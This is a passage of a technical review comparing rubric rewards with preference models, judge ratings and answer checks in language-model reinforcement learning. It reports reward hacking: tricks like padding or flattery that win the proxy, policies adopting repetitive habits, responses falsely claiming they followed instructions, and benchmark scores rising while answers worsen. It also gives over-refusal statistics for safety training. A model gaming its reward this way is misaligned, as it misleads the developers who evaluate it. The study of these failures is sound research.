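At $\beta=0.02$, the ratio of final to initial probability is 148 times as large for a response with a proxy reward of 1.0 as for one with a reward of 0.9.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Quality then amounts to a rank: a response with $r^*=0.8$ beats 80% of what the starting policy writes. The theorem also assumes that $f$ only reorders the responses, which leaves the proxy rewards spread evenly too. Under these assumptions, the divergence depends on $\beta$ alone, and the trained policy beats the starting policy with probability

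$$W=\int_0^1 q(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad q(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}.$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of a response whose proxy reward is $u$. The win rate is therefore an average of true quality weighted by $q(u)$, which grows exponentially with the proxy reward. The table shows five cases at three strengths of training, with the divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

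| How the proxy ranks responses | $\beta=1$ (0.04 nats) | $\beta=0.2$ (0.65 nats) | $\beta=0.02$ (2.9 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Bottom nine tenths in reverse order | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

At $\beta=0.02$, the trained policy's responses have an average proxy reward of 0.98. Reversing the order of the bottom half of responses has no noticeable effect, because the policy hardly ever writes them any more. If the top half is reversed instead, a response with a proxy reward of 0.98 has a true quality of $1.5-0.98=0.52$. The policy is then barely better than when it started, though it has moved a long way. It was better when it had moved only 0.65 nats, so quality rises and then falls as training continues,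 as is usual in over-optimisation.

The first two columns qualify the theorem, because after very light training it hardly matters which half contains the errors. At 2.9 nats, a proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly gives excellent results, but at 0.65 nats it leaves the policy slightly worse than it was before training. The size of the misranked region also matters, and reversing the top tenth does far less harm than reversing the top half.

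### Tricks and ties

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that the proxy reward depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses must earn the same reward. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where padding, flattery or anything else lets a mediocre response outscore a good one.

The formula can cover such tricks if we replace $f^{-1}(u)$ with the average true quality of all responses with proxy reward $u$. Suppose that 5% of the starting policy's responses contain a trick that puts them at the top of the proxy ranking, that these responses are of average quality, and that the proxy ranks all the others perfectly. At $\beta=0.02$ the win rate is then 0.54, and it rises only to 0.79 if 1% of responses contain the trick. Training goes wrong even though the proxy makes no errors among the honest responses, because the win rate depends on the true quality of the responses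 at the top of the proxy ranking.

The theorem also assumes there are no ties, which are common with rubrics. Suppose a rubric gives full marks to the best 40% of responses. However hard one trains, the optimal policy can at most put all its probability on that 40%, in the same proportions as before. Its win rate therefore can't exceed 0.80, nor its divergence 0.92 nats. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that excellent and merely great responses easily tie. With ties counted as errors, their rubrics written from the prompt alone picked the better of two strong responses 40.3% of the time, compared with 66.2% for weaker responses.

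Scoring criteria only as met or not met contributes to ties. When Fan and colleagues rounded the judge's continuous scores this way, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 31.4%. High scores don't guarantee a learning signal, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) therefore tracks the spread of scores in each group. In about three quarters of its groups, every response scored at least 0.8.

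*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) proves a theorem that allows ties, because it treats a rubric as something a response either satisfies or doesn't. In the theorem, training makes the smallest shift in the policy, measured by KL divergence, that raises the probability of satisfying the rubric to some level $\alpha$. Suppose a new rubric is at least as hard to satisfy as the old one, and the responses that satisfy the old one are of at least average quality. If the responses that satisfy the new rubric are better on average than those that satisfy the old one, then training on the new rubric produces a better policy than training on the old one, provided that $\alpha$ is above the starting policy's rate of satisfying the new rubric.

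For example, suppose the old rubric accepts the best 40% of responses and the new one accepts the best 10%. At $\alpha=0.9$, the trained policy has an average quality of 0.75 under the old rubric and 0.90 under the new one. But the new rubric requires a shift of 1.8 nats, compared with 0.55 for the old. If training stops at 0.55 nats for both policies, the one trained on the new rubric has an average quality of only 0.71, below the old rubric's 0.75. The theorem therefore supports strict rubrics only when training can go far enough to satisfy them.

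### Weighting verdicts by what they reveal

A weighted sum produces ties because it discards information about which criteria a response met. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* presents a method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), that uses the whole pattern of verdicts. RRT treats criteria like exam questions, some of which are harder than others and some of which better separate strong candidates from weak ones.

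Every response $i$ has an unknown quality $z_i$. Every criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j>0$, and

$$P(\text{response } i \text{ meets criterion } j)=\Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A response whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance. If $a_j$ is large, the probability climbs steeply around that point, so the verdict reveals a lot about which side the response is on. If $a_j$ is near zero, good and bad responses pass about equally often. RRT assumes that quality follows a normal distribution before any verdicts arrive, and uses the most probable quality given all the verdicts as the reward.

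Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth the same number of points, each with a discrimination of 1, and difficulties of 0 and 2. A response of average quality meets the easier criterion half the time and the harder one about 2% of the time. The possible rewards are:

| Criteria met | Weighted sum | RRT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| Easier only | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Harder only | 0.50 | 0.62 |
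| Both | 1.00 | 1.39 |

The weighted sum gives the two middle responses the same score, while RRT gives a higher score to the one that met the harder criterion. An unlikely verdict is stronger evidence than a likely one. When a response has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, a pass influences the estimate nine times as strongly as a failure would, and at 90%, the ratio is reversed.

This way of breaking ties depends on the choice of curve. The paper proves that with a logistic curve in place of $\Phi$, the ranking depends only on the total discrimination of the criteria met, not on their difficulty. On medical prompts, with discriminations held equal, the normal curve separated 83.3% of the pairs tied on the number of criteria met, and the logistic curve separated none. Yet the two curves fit the observed verdicts almost equally well, so the data provide little evidence about whether those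 ties should be broken this way.

The paper's main theorem compares all possible ways of turning verdicts into a score. The measure is the squared rate at which the expected score rises with quality, divided by the score's variance. If two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights maximizes this ratio at every level of quality. A hard criterion, for instance, barely distinguishes between weak responses, since nearly all of them fail it. The best weights therefore change as the policy improves.

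This is less damaging for the weighted sum because, by a companion theorem, its expected value under the same model always rises with quality. The sum is still noisier than necessary, and RRT's reward only approximates the ideal score.

In RRT, a small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text and the prompt, and training updates the network with each new batch of verdicts. Before training policies with RRT, the researchers tested how well it could predict a hidden verdict from the response's other verdicts. They measured how often a method gave a higher probability to a met criterion than to an unmet one. RRT did so 79.5% of the time, against 69.3% for averaging the other verdicts. But most of that lead came from estimating which criteria are hard. When the task was to tell which responses met a given criterion, both methods scored 65.8%. This result matters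 for GRPO because it compares responses to the same prompt.

The training results are similarly modest. Averaged over four datasets, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RRT met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained with the weighted sum. With RRT, a 2-billion-parameter model met 0.2 points fewer and an 8-billion-parameter model met 0.1 points more. Each condition had only one training run. The difference in length was clearer, as the 2-billion-parameter model's typical response became 134% longer under the weighted sum and 22% longer under RRT, for nearly the same score.

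RRT can also reduce judge calls by judging only the criteria likely to be most informative about the current responses. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained with ordinary GRPO on all of them.

### When criteria do not share one quality

RRT assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect a single quality, but the paper's own diagnostics suggest that they often have little in common. Across the four datasets, the average correlation between verdicts on two criteria of the same rubric was between 0.04 and 0.12. The fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, but there was little dependence to explain. When the researchers split rubrics randomly in half and ranked the same responses by the points from each half, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.27.

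The assumption fails most clearly when criteria conflict. A medical rubric might ask for six possible causes of a symptom and also for a brief answer. A fuller response is more likely to meet the first criterion but less likely to meet the second, so the two pass probabilities can't both rise with quality, as RRT requires. The paper suggests using several quality scales for such rubrics.

A less visible problem is that RRT treats whatever makes verdicts rise together as quality. If the judge is lenient towards long responses, RRT counts length as quality. The researchers simulated this by changing verdicts in favour of longer responses, then compared the resulting advantages with the original ones. In all 19 settings tested, a version of RRT fitted to each rubric separately preserved the advantages less well than a plain count of criteria met. When the errors instead fell at random on 30%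 of the criteria, RRT did better than the count in all 19. This is because RRT can discount a few unreliable criteria but can't separate quality from an error that most criteria share.

RRT also ignores the points that the rubric's author assigned. In the boric acid example, where the weighted sum ties A and C, C meets five criteria and A meets four. If all the criteria had the same difficulty and discrimination, RRT would rank C's wrong answer higher. An essential safety warning could also count for little if responses that include it are no better in other ways, because a criterion can be important without its verdict indicating much about overall quality.

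### Overlapping criteria and unusual verdicts

Criteria can also overlap too much. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, prove a bound on the chance that a rubric prefers the worse of two responses:

$$P(\text{wrong preference})\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right).$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better response, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the criteria's errors. The bound requires every criterion to favour the better response on average. If $m$ equally good criteria have equal weights and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they are equivalent to only $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent criteria. At a correlation of 0.1, twenty criteria are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above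 ten.

The bound is too loose to predict actual error rates. For twenty criteria that each favour the better response 65% of the time, the maximum error rate it gives is 37% if the criteria are independent and 71% if their correlation is 0.1, which is worse than random guessing. The bound is more useful for setting weights. The researchers chose weights that cancel the correlations, which requires no labelled data. On JudgeBench, a test of judges, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%, a difference of about 12 of the 350 pairs.

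Other work changes when GRPO normalises rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider a group of two responses and two criteria. If one response meets neither criterion, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one or both, because it adds the verdicts before normalising. Normalising each criterion's verdicts first doubles the advantage when the response meets both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding first maps many different combinations of rewards to the same advantage. Liu and colleagues tested their method on tool use, mathematics and programming, with two or three rewards at a time, but not on rubrics.

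Normalising met-or-not verdicts separately for each criterion divides a criterion's weight by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of the group that meets it. In a group of 16, this multiplies the weight by 2 if 8 responses meet the criterion, and by 4.1 if 15 do. The lone failure in the second case therefore counts about twice as much as it otherwise would, even if the judge marked it wrongly. For the boric acid responses, normalising separately breaks the tie, since only C fails to name ethanol, but the advantages become just 0.08 for A and 0.01 for C.

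*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) instead normalises groups of related criteria, so that each group has equal influence however many criteria or points it contains. This stops ten criteria about style from outweighing one about safety, but it also means the rubric's writer can't use points to give one group more weight. If every response fails an essential criterion, rescaling the scores within the group could hide the failure by giving the best response full credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* prevents this by keeping a failing group's score below the pass mark.

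DIVA, a method compared in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. It weights each criterion roughly by $p(1-p)$, which favours criteria that divide the group evenly. The policy trained with DIVA scored 73.1% of the available points, versus 73.8% for the ordinary weighted sum, again with one run each.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the weights unchanged and omits a random selection of criteria at each step, the same ones for the whole group. On average, this only rescales the differences between responses, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change of scale. It also adds noise, which is greatest for responses whose lead comes from one heavily weighted criterion. If each criterion has an even chance of being omitted, a five-point lead from a single criterion has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 1.1 if five criteria contribute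 a point each. Dropout makes it harder for a policy to gain reward from one criterion that the judge scores too generously, but it also weakens the signal from a criterion that is decisive, such as naming the right solvent.

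## Training experiments that compare rubrics with preference labels

These proofs don't show whether a rubric trains a better policy than preference labels. To find out, researchers have to train the same starting model once with each kind of reward. OpenAI did this for safety in 2024, Viswanathan and colleagues did it for instruction following in 2025, and other groups have made similar comparisons in 2026.

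### Rules and human labels for refusing harmful requests

Mu and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would refuse harmful requests politely and answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. Their guidelines assigned each request one of three types of reply: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal for people considering self-harm, or a full answer. For each type, the researchers listed which propositions should be true of the reply and which should be false.

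The reward added a grader model's probability $\phi_i$ for each proposition, weighted by $w_i$, to the score of a reward model $r_{\text{help}}$, which the researchers had trained on human preferences about helpfulness alone:

$$R(x,y)=r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

To set the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as judgemental language, and a response with the forbidden content. The rules already determined how the four should rank, so nobody had to compare them by hand. The weights then minimised a hinge loss over all pairs in which $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$:

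$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_a,y_b)\in D}\max\big(0,\;1+R(x,y_b)-R(x,y_a)\big).$$

A pair stops contributing to the loss once the better response leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model scores a harmful answer 2 points above a refusal, the rules must score the refusal at least 3 points above the harmful answer. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. The only human labels needed for the rules covered 518 responses. The researchers labelled these themselves and used the labels to refine the grader's instructions.

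For comparison, annotators who had worked with the guidelines for months rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The researchers added these ratings to the helpfulness data and trained a second reward model. They trained a third policy without safety data. Members of the team then judged responses from all three policies without knowing which policy had produced each one.

| Safety training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
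|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human preferences | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained on human preferences was the safest, but the policy trained with rules refused far fewer harmless requests. F1, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, counts both kinds of error equally, and even the policy without safety training has a higher F1 than the one trained on human safety preferences. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse than needless refusals could still reasonably choose the policy trained on human preferences. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, it would be a better choice than the policy trained with rules once an unsafe answer was more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. The policy trained on human preferences was also safer in an automated test on 790 unsafe prompts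 from real conversations. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, classified 98.8% of its responses as safe, compared with 95.2% for the policy trained with rules.

The needless refusals came partly from gaps in the human data. The first policy trained on those data refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data included a refusal rated as poor, so the reward model scored refusals almost the same as helpful answers. The researchers added refusals by hand as examples of poor responses and retrained the policy, which produced the figures in the table. Further repairs to the data might have reduced the refusals more. Rules don't depend on such examples, because they penalise a needless refusal whenever the policy writes one.

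The rule-based reward in this experiment included a reward model trained on preference labels, so the experiment doesn't show that rules can replace such labels. When Mu and colleagues left out that model's score on safety prompts, needless refusals rose slightly. When they added the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety data, needless refusals fell by 16%. The rules therefore worked best as a correction to a preference model. The researchers also expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging the quality of an essay.

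### Checklists against two reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the broader claim in the title of their paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), used 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each instruction and scored pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy against it. They then trained the policy with DPO on the pairs whose scores differed most.

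The researchers repeated the procedure with other ways of choosing the better response. Two reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), each labelled pairs, and the researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in reward. In another run, the same 72-billion-parameter judge gave each response 25 overall scores without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | Checklist |
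|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, lenient marking | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| IFEval, strict marking | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

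IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether responses meet the requirements stated in an instruction. The FollowBench figures count only responses that satisfy every constraint. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use more general requests and report how often a judge prefers the policy's answer to one from GPT-4.

The checklist was the only reward that improved all five benchmarks, although the gain on IFEval was only 0.1 points under strict marking. It also gave the best results on all three tests of stated requirements, so the paper's title is right about those, but it is wrong about general requests. Skywork did slightly better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and led by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, and about half of that lead remained after adjusting for length. Even ArmoRM, which did worse than the checklist elsewhere, beat it on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues cite the paper in their survey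 as evidence that checklists "consistently" outperform scalar reward models, but the paper's own tables contradict this.

On FollowBench, training with the checklist helped with instructions that restrict what an answer should cover, for example by requiring an answer about interest rates to consider inflation. The starting model satisfied 60.0% of these instructions. The checklist raised this to 66.4%, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8% and ArmoRM to 58.4%. On formatting constraints, all three trained policies scored between 62.0% and 64.0%. These results fit the researchers' explanation that a checklist makes a policy attend to the whole instruction, whereas other rewards may let it ignore parts.

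Using different rewards also led to different training pairs. In one example, the instruction was to write a sentence using the word "dense", and both responses were acceptable. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with the checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6. A filter that keeps the pairs with the largest score differences is likely to keep this pair under Skywork, even though neither sentence is clearly better, and discard it under the checklist. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

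### How much came from a larger model

The judge in this experiment was ten times the size of the policy. A larger model can detect mistakes that a smaller one misses, and training on its judgments passes some of that ability to the policy. Part of the gain attributed to the checklist may therefore have come from the model that wrote and applied it. Viswanathan and colleagues list their reliance on a larger teacher model as a limitation.

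Two other runs show that a large teacher was not enough by itself. Training with the same judge but no checklist left the policy below the starting model on every row of the table. Fine-tuning the policy on the larger model's own answers also lowered its scores, to 69.9 on FollowBench and 32.6 on Arena-Hard. The checklist made the larger model a more useful teacher. But that model also wrote the checklist, after seeing sample responses and listing the ways they could fail, so the checklist itself could pass on knowledge that the policy lacked.

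The comparison with reward models is harder to interpret because the reward models differed from the judge in type and were also smaller. A fairer test would use a judge and a reward model of the same size, neither larger than the policy. OpenAI's experiment came close to this. The policy, grader and reward models used for the results in its table were all in the same size class, so a larger grader can't explain the advantage of the rules.

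Viswanathan and colleagues also used existing reward models trained on preferences about other prompts, so their results don't show how checklists compare with new preference labels for the same 130,000 instructions. Collecting enough labels could be expensive. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 responses from other models to a reward model's training data did not help it guide the policy. They note that other researchers have succeeded with such responses, but used up to 20 million samples. A rubric needs less data because its author can state a general principle directly.

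### The same reward model in two later experiments

Two experiments in 2026 tested rubrics against an identical reward model, an 8-billion-parameter successor to the Skywork model above, and reached opposite results.

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 13,000 prompts that asked for writing, advice on decisions, or text that met explicit constraints. GPT-5 wrote a rubric from each prompt without seeing any responses. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether a response met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The researchers kept the prompts, training settings and amount of training the same and changed only the reward.

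| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and holistic rating | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, holistic rating and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The rubric's average was higher almost entirely because of IFEval, where it led Skywork by 8.6 points. It was 1.0 point ahead on IFBench, another test of precise instructions, and 0.8 points behind on WritingBench. Adding code to the reward also helped most on IFEval, which is unsurprising because both the code and IFEval check requirements such as length and formatting.

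In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, by contrast, the Skywork reward model produced a much better policy than the rubrics did. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 6,400 chat prompts and used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the rubrics. The starting model scored 61.8 on a newer version of Arena-Hard. Averaged over the last third of training, the policy scored 67.4 with the rubric reward and 77.1 with Skywork. Overtraining explains only a small part of this gap, because the rubric policy never scored above 70.8. Giving each group of related criteria equal influence raised the rubric policy's late average to 72.5, still well below Skywork's.

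The results most likely disagree because the benchmarks measure different things. IFEval checks individual requirements, much as a rubric does. In Arena-Hard, a judge chooses between whole answers, which is the kind of choice a reward model is trained to predict. In the RLCF results, too, the checklist did better on stated requirements and Skywork did better on general requests. The two newer experiments also used different training prompts and judges, so the benchmarks may not fully explain the disagreement. But three comparisons now suggest that each reward does best on tests that resemble it. A developer whose users write detailed specifications therefore has more reason to choose a rubric than one whose users want a good conversation.

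*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* compared rubric rewards with preference rewards only on chat because it found no specialised preference reward models readily available for science or medicine. In those fields, a developer may have to choose between writing rubrics and paying experts to compare thousands of answers.

### Predicting preferences and training a policy

Researchers often test a reward without training a policy on it. A benchmark such as RewardBench contains pairs of responses, one of which is known to be better, and measures how often the reward ranks that response higher. Reward models usually do well on these tests. In RewardBench's difficult chat category, the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM were right 89.9% and 76.8% of the time, and the checklist scores of Viswanathan and colleagues were right 80.7% of the time. On safety, both reward models scored above 90%, while the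 checklist scored 71.4%.

These scores predict poorly how well a reward trains a policy. On a newer version of RewardBench, Weng and colleagues' rubric scores were right 77.0% of the time, while the newer Skywork model was right 84.1% of the time. Yet in their experiment, the policy trained on the rubric scored higher on average. One reason may be that a benchmark counts errors on all its pairs equally, but errors among the highest-reward responses matter most once training has moved far from the starting policy.

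An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* presents ReVeR, a reward model that writes a rubric for each instruction and judges every response separately. The paper compares it with reward models that also write rubrics but judge responses in pairs. The most accurate pairwise model produced a policy whose responses included claims that they followed the instructions, and the policy's IFEval score fell below that of the starting model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that rubric-based comparisons agreed with human preferences more often than strong scalar reward models did on four benchmarks. That agreement is better than the RLCF checklists achieved, but it doesn't show that the comparisons would train a better policy.

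### Combining the two

Rubrics and preference models seem to be good at different things, so a natural step is to use both, most simply by adding their rewards. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, a model trained on the sum scored 78.1 on Arena-Hard, 10.7 points more than with the rubric alone but only 1.0 more than with the preference model, Skywork, alone.

A plain sum counts some qualities twice, because a reward model also favours many of the things a rubric asks for. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the preference score the rubric could predict and kept only the remainder:

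$$u=\frac{p-\beta^\top d}{\tau}.$$

Here $p$ is a response's preference score relative to its group, $d$ contains its scores on the rubric's groups of criteria, $\beta$ holds the regression coefficients that best predict $p$ from $d$, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the part of $p$ that $d$ does not predict. If a response is preferred only because it is accurate, and the rubric already covers accuracy, $u$ is close to zero. The method removes the overlap between the rubric's own groups in the same way, then gives every group and $u$ equal weight. This raised the score to 79.6, which is 2.5 points above Skywork alone. For general chat, adding a preference model to a rubric therefore helped much more than adding a rubric to a preference model.

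Another approach uses a preference model to judge overall quality and written criteria only to penalise faults. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference models remain valuable because they capture qualities that are hard to write down, while a rubric covers only what its author thought to include. Its method, Dynalize, writes new rules as faults appear. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also added explicit rules to a preference score, but OpenAI wrote them before training.

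Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their rewards and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time. A judge checks every new response against the current list, and each penalty that applies costs half a point:

$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{pref}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t}h_j(x,y),$$

where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list at step $t$ and $h_j$ is 1 if the response has fault $j$. Penalties leave the list once the policy stops triggering them.

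The researchers tested Dynalize on clinical counselling and creative writing. In both, when they trained on the reward model alone, the reward kept rising but the benchmark score rose and then fell.

| | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
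| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither word is a fault in a single response, so a reward model that scores one response at a time is unlikely to lower the score for either. The language model that writes the penalties can detect the repetition because it processes many responses together.

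More preference data did not solve the problem. The researchers built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred response avoided the known faults, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out preferences hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When the researchers trained a new policy with it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the faults were new.

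The objection about larger judges applies less to Dynalize, because its judge was about the same size as the policy. But a larger model, GLM 5.2, both wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, so part of the gain there may reflect that model's biases. With a different grader, Kimi K3, training on the reward model alone still lowered the score from 3.85 to 3.54, which suggests that the decline was real. The study supports adding written criteria to a preference model, but it can't show whether the preference model was needed, because it didn't train a policy on a rubric alone.

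Preference labels can also help create a rubric-based reward. To produce training data for ReVeR, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* used a large model to write a rubric from each instruction and then score the preferred and rejected responses separately. It kept an example only if the preferred response scored higher, which happened for 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. In about a fifth of all pairs, the rejected response scored higher. The labels alone don't show whether the rubric or the label was wrong in those cases. Two smaller models, one for writing rubrics and one for judging, were then trained on the remaining examples.

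The researchers also trained the rubric writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its rubric led the judge to pick the response labelled as preferred. This made the scores more accurate on preference benchmarks, but the rubrics agreed less closely with those written by experts. The reward encouraged criteria that distinguish between two particular responses, and these can differ from the criteria a good answer must meet. For example, if both responses to a medical question include an essential warning, a criterion requiring the warning doesn't separate them, so the rubric writer earns no extra reward for including it.

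## Training experiments that compare rubrics with judge ratings, reference answers and verifiable rewards

Instead of using a rubric, a language model judge can rate each response from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer. For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so training needs no judge. These alternatives take less work than writing a rubric for every prompt, so rubrics are worth the effort only if they train a better policy.

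### One judge, with and without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards, on medical prompts and separately on science prompts. GPT-4o-mini judged all the responses. Two of the rewards used no rubric. One was a holistic rating based only on the prompt and the response, and the other was a rating that also took into account a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. The other rewards used rubrics. One applied the same four generic criteria to every prompt, such as being concise and free of factual errors. Two used instance-specific rubrics, one with a weighted sum and the other with implicit aggregation.

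Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. It beat the holistic rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain on a score of 35% would be about 2.5 points. Its lead over reference-based ratings was smaller. Generic criteria did worse than instance-specific ones, which the researchers attributed to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires.

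Comparing implicit aggregation with the holistic rating isolates the rubric's effect on the judge, because the same judge returned one number from 1 to 10 in both cases and only the rubric in its instructions differed. But the rubrics also contained information that the holistic judge lacked, because language models had written them from the reference answers. A second experiment helps to separate the effect of this information from the effect of using a rubric. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

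| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Holistic rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the holistic rating by 12.0 points. Showing the judge the reference answer without a rubric gained 7.8 of those points, and turning that answer into criteria added the other 4.2. A rubric written without a reference answer still beat the holistic rating by 8.1 points, but a stronger model than the judge wrote it and could have passed on some of its medical knowledge through the rubric. The paper says even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" reference-based ratings, but the lead in the table is 0.3 points.

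### What a shared judge does to the medical result

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the trained policies on HealthBench. If it tends to accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" when a criterion requires specific warning signs, a policy trained on its grades can learn to write such vague advice and will get credit for it again in the test.

The rival policies had also trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores, so the shared judge alone doesn't favour rubrics. But HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics. Training with rubrics teaches a policy to get the judge to mark specific criteria as met, which is also what HealthBench measures, while training on holistic ratings teaches it to raise the judge's overall rating. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria separately from the training rubrics, so the rubric-trained policy can't have learned the test's own checklist, but it could still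 have learned how this judge applies checklists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that HealthBench coverage can rise while answers get worse by other criteria.

The multiple-choice result avoids this problem. A program extracts the chosen letter, and a language model is used only when the extraction fails. The researchers had selected science prompts to match GPQA-Diamond's subjects, but they used the same prompts for every reward. They also shuffled the answer options and averaged ten evaluations of each model. The error bars show how much a finished model's score varies across these evaluations, but not how much a second training run would change it, which matters for a gain this small.

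Weng and colleagues tested the same question with a different judge. In their comparison of rubrics with the Skywork reward model, they also trained a policy on holistic ratings from 0 to 10. On IFEval, which a program marks, the holistic policy scored 64.6 and the rubric policy 64.7. On WritingBench, where a language model judges the writing, the holistic policy scored 53.2 and the rubric policy 57.9. On a newer version of RewardBench, however, the judge picked the better response more often with holistic ratings (80.0%) than with rubric scores (77.0%). Using both raised this to 84.7%, so each method seems to avoid some of the errors made with the other.

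### Adding a rubric to an answer check

Checking a mathematics solution against a known answer requires no judge, but it rewards or penalises every step alike. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model judge each step of 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, while in solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% were correct. Training on the answer check would have reinforced those wrong steps and discouraged the correct ones.

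A rubric that produces one score for the whole response has the same defect. Xie and colleagues therefore had the judge assign each criterion to a numbered step of the solution. For a token in step $k$ of response $i$, the advantage is

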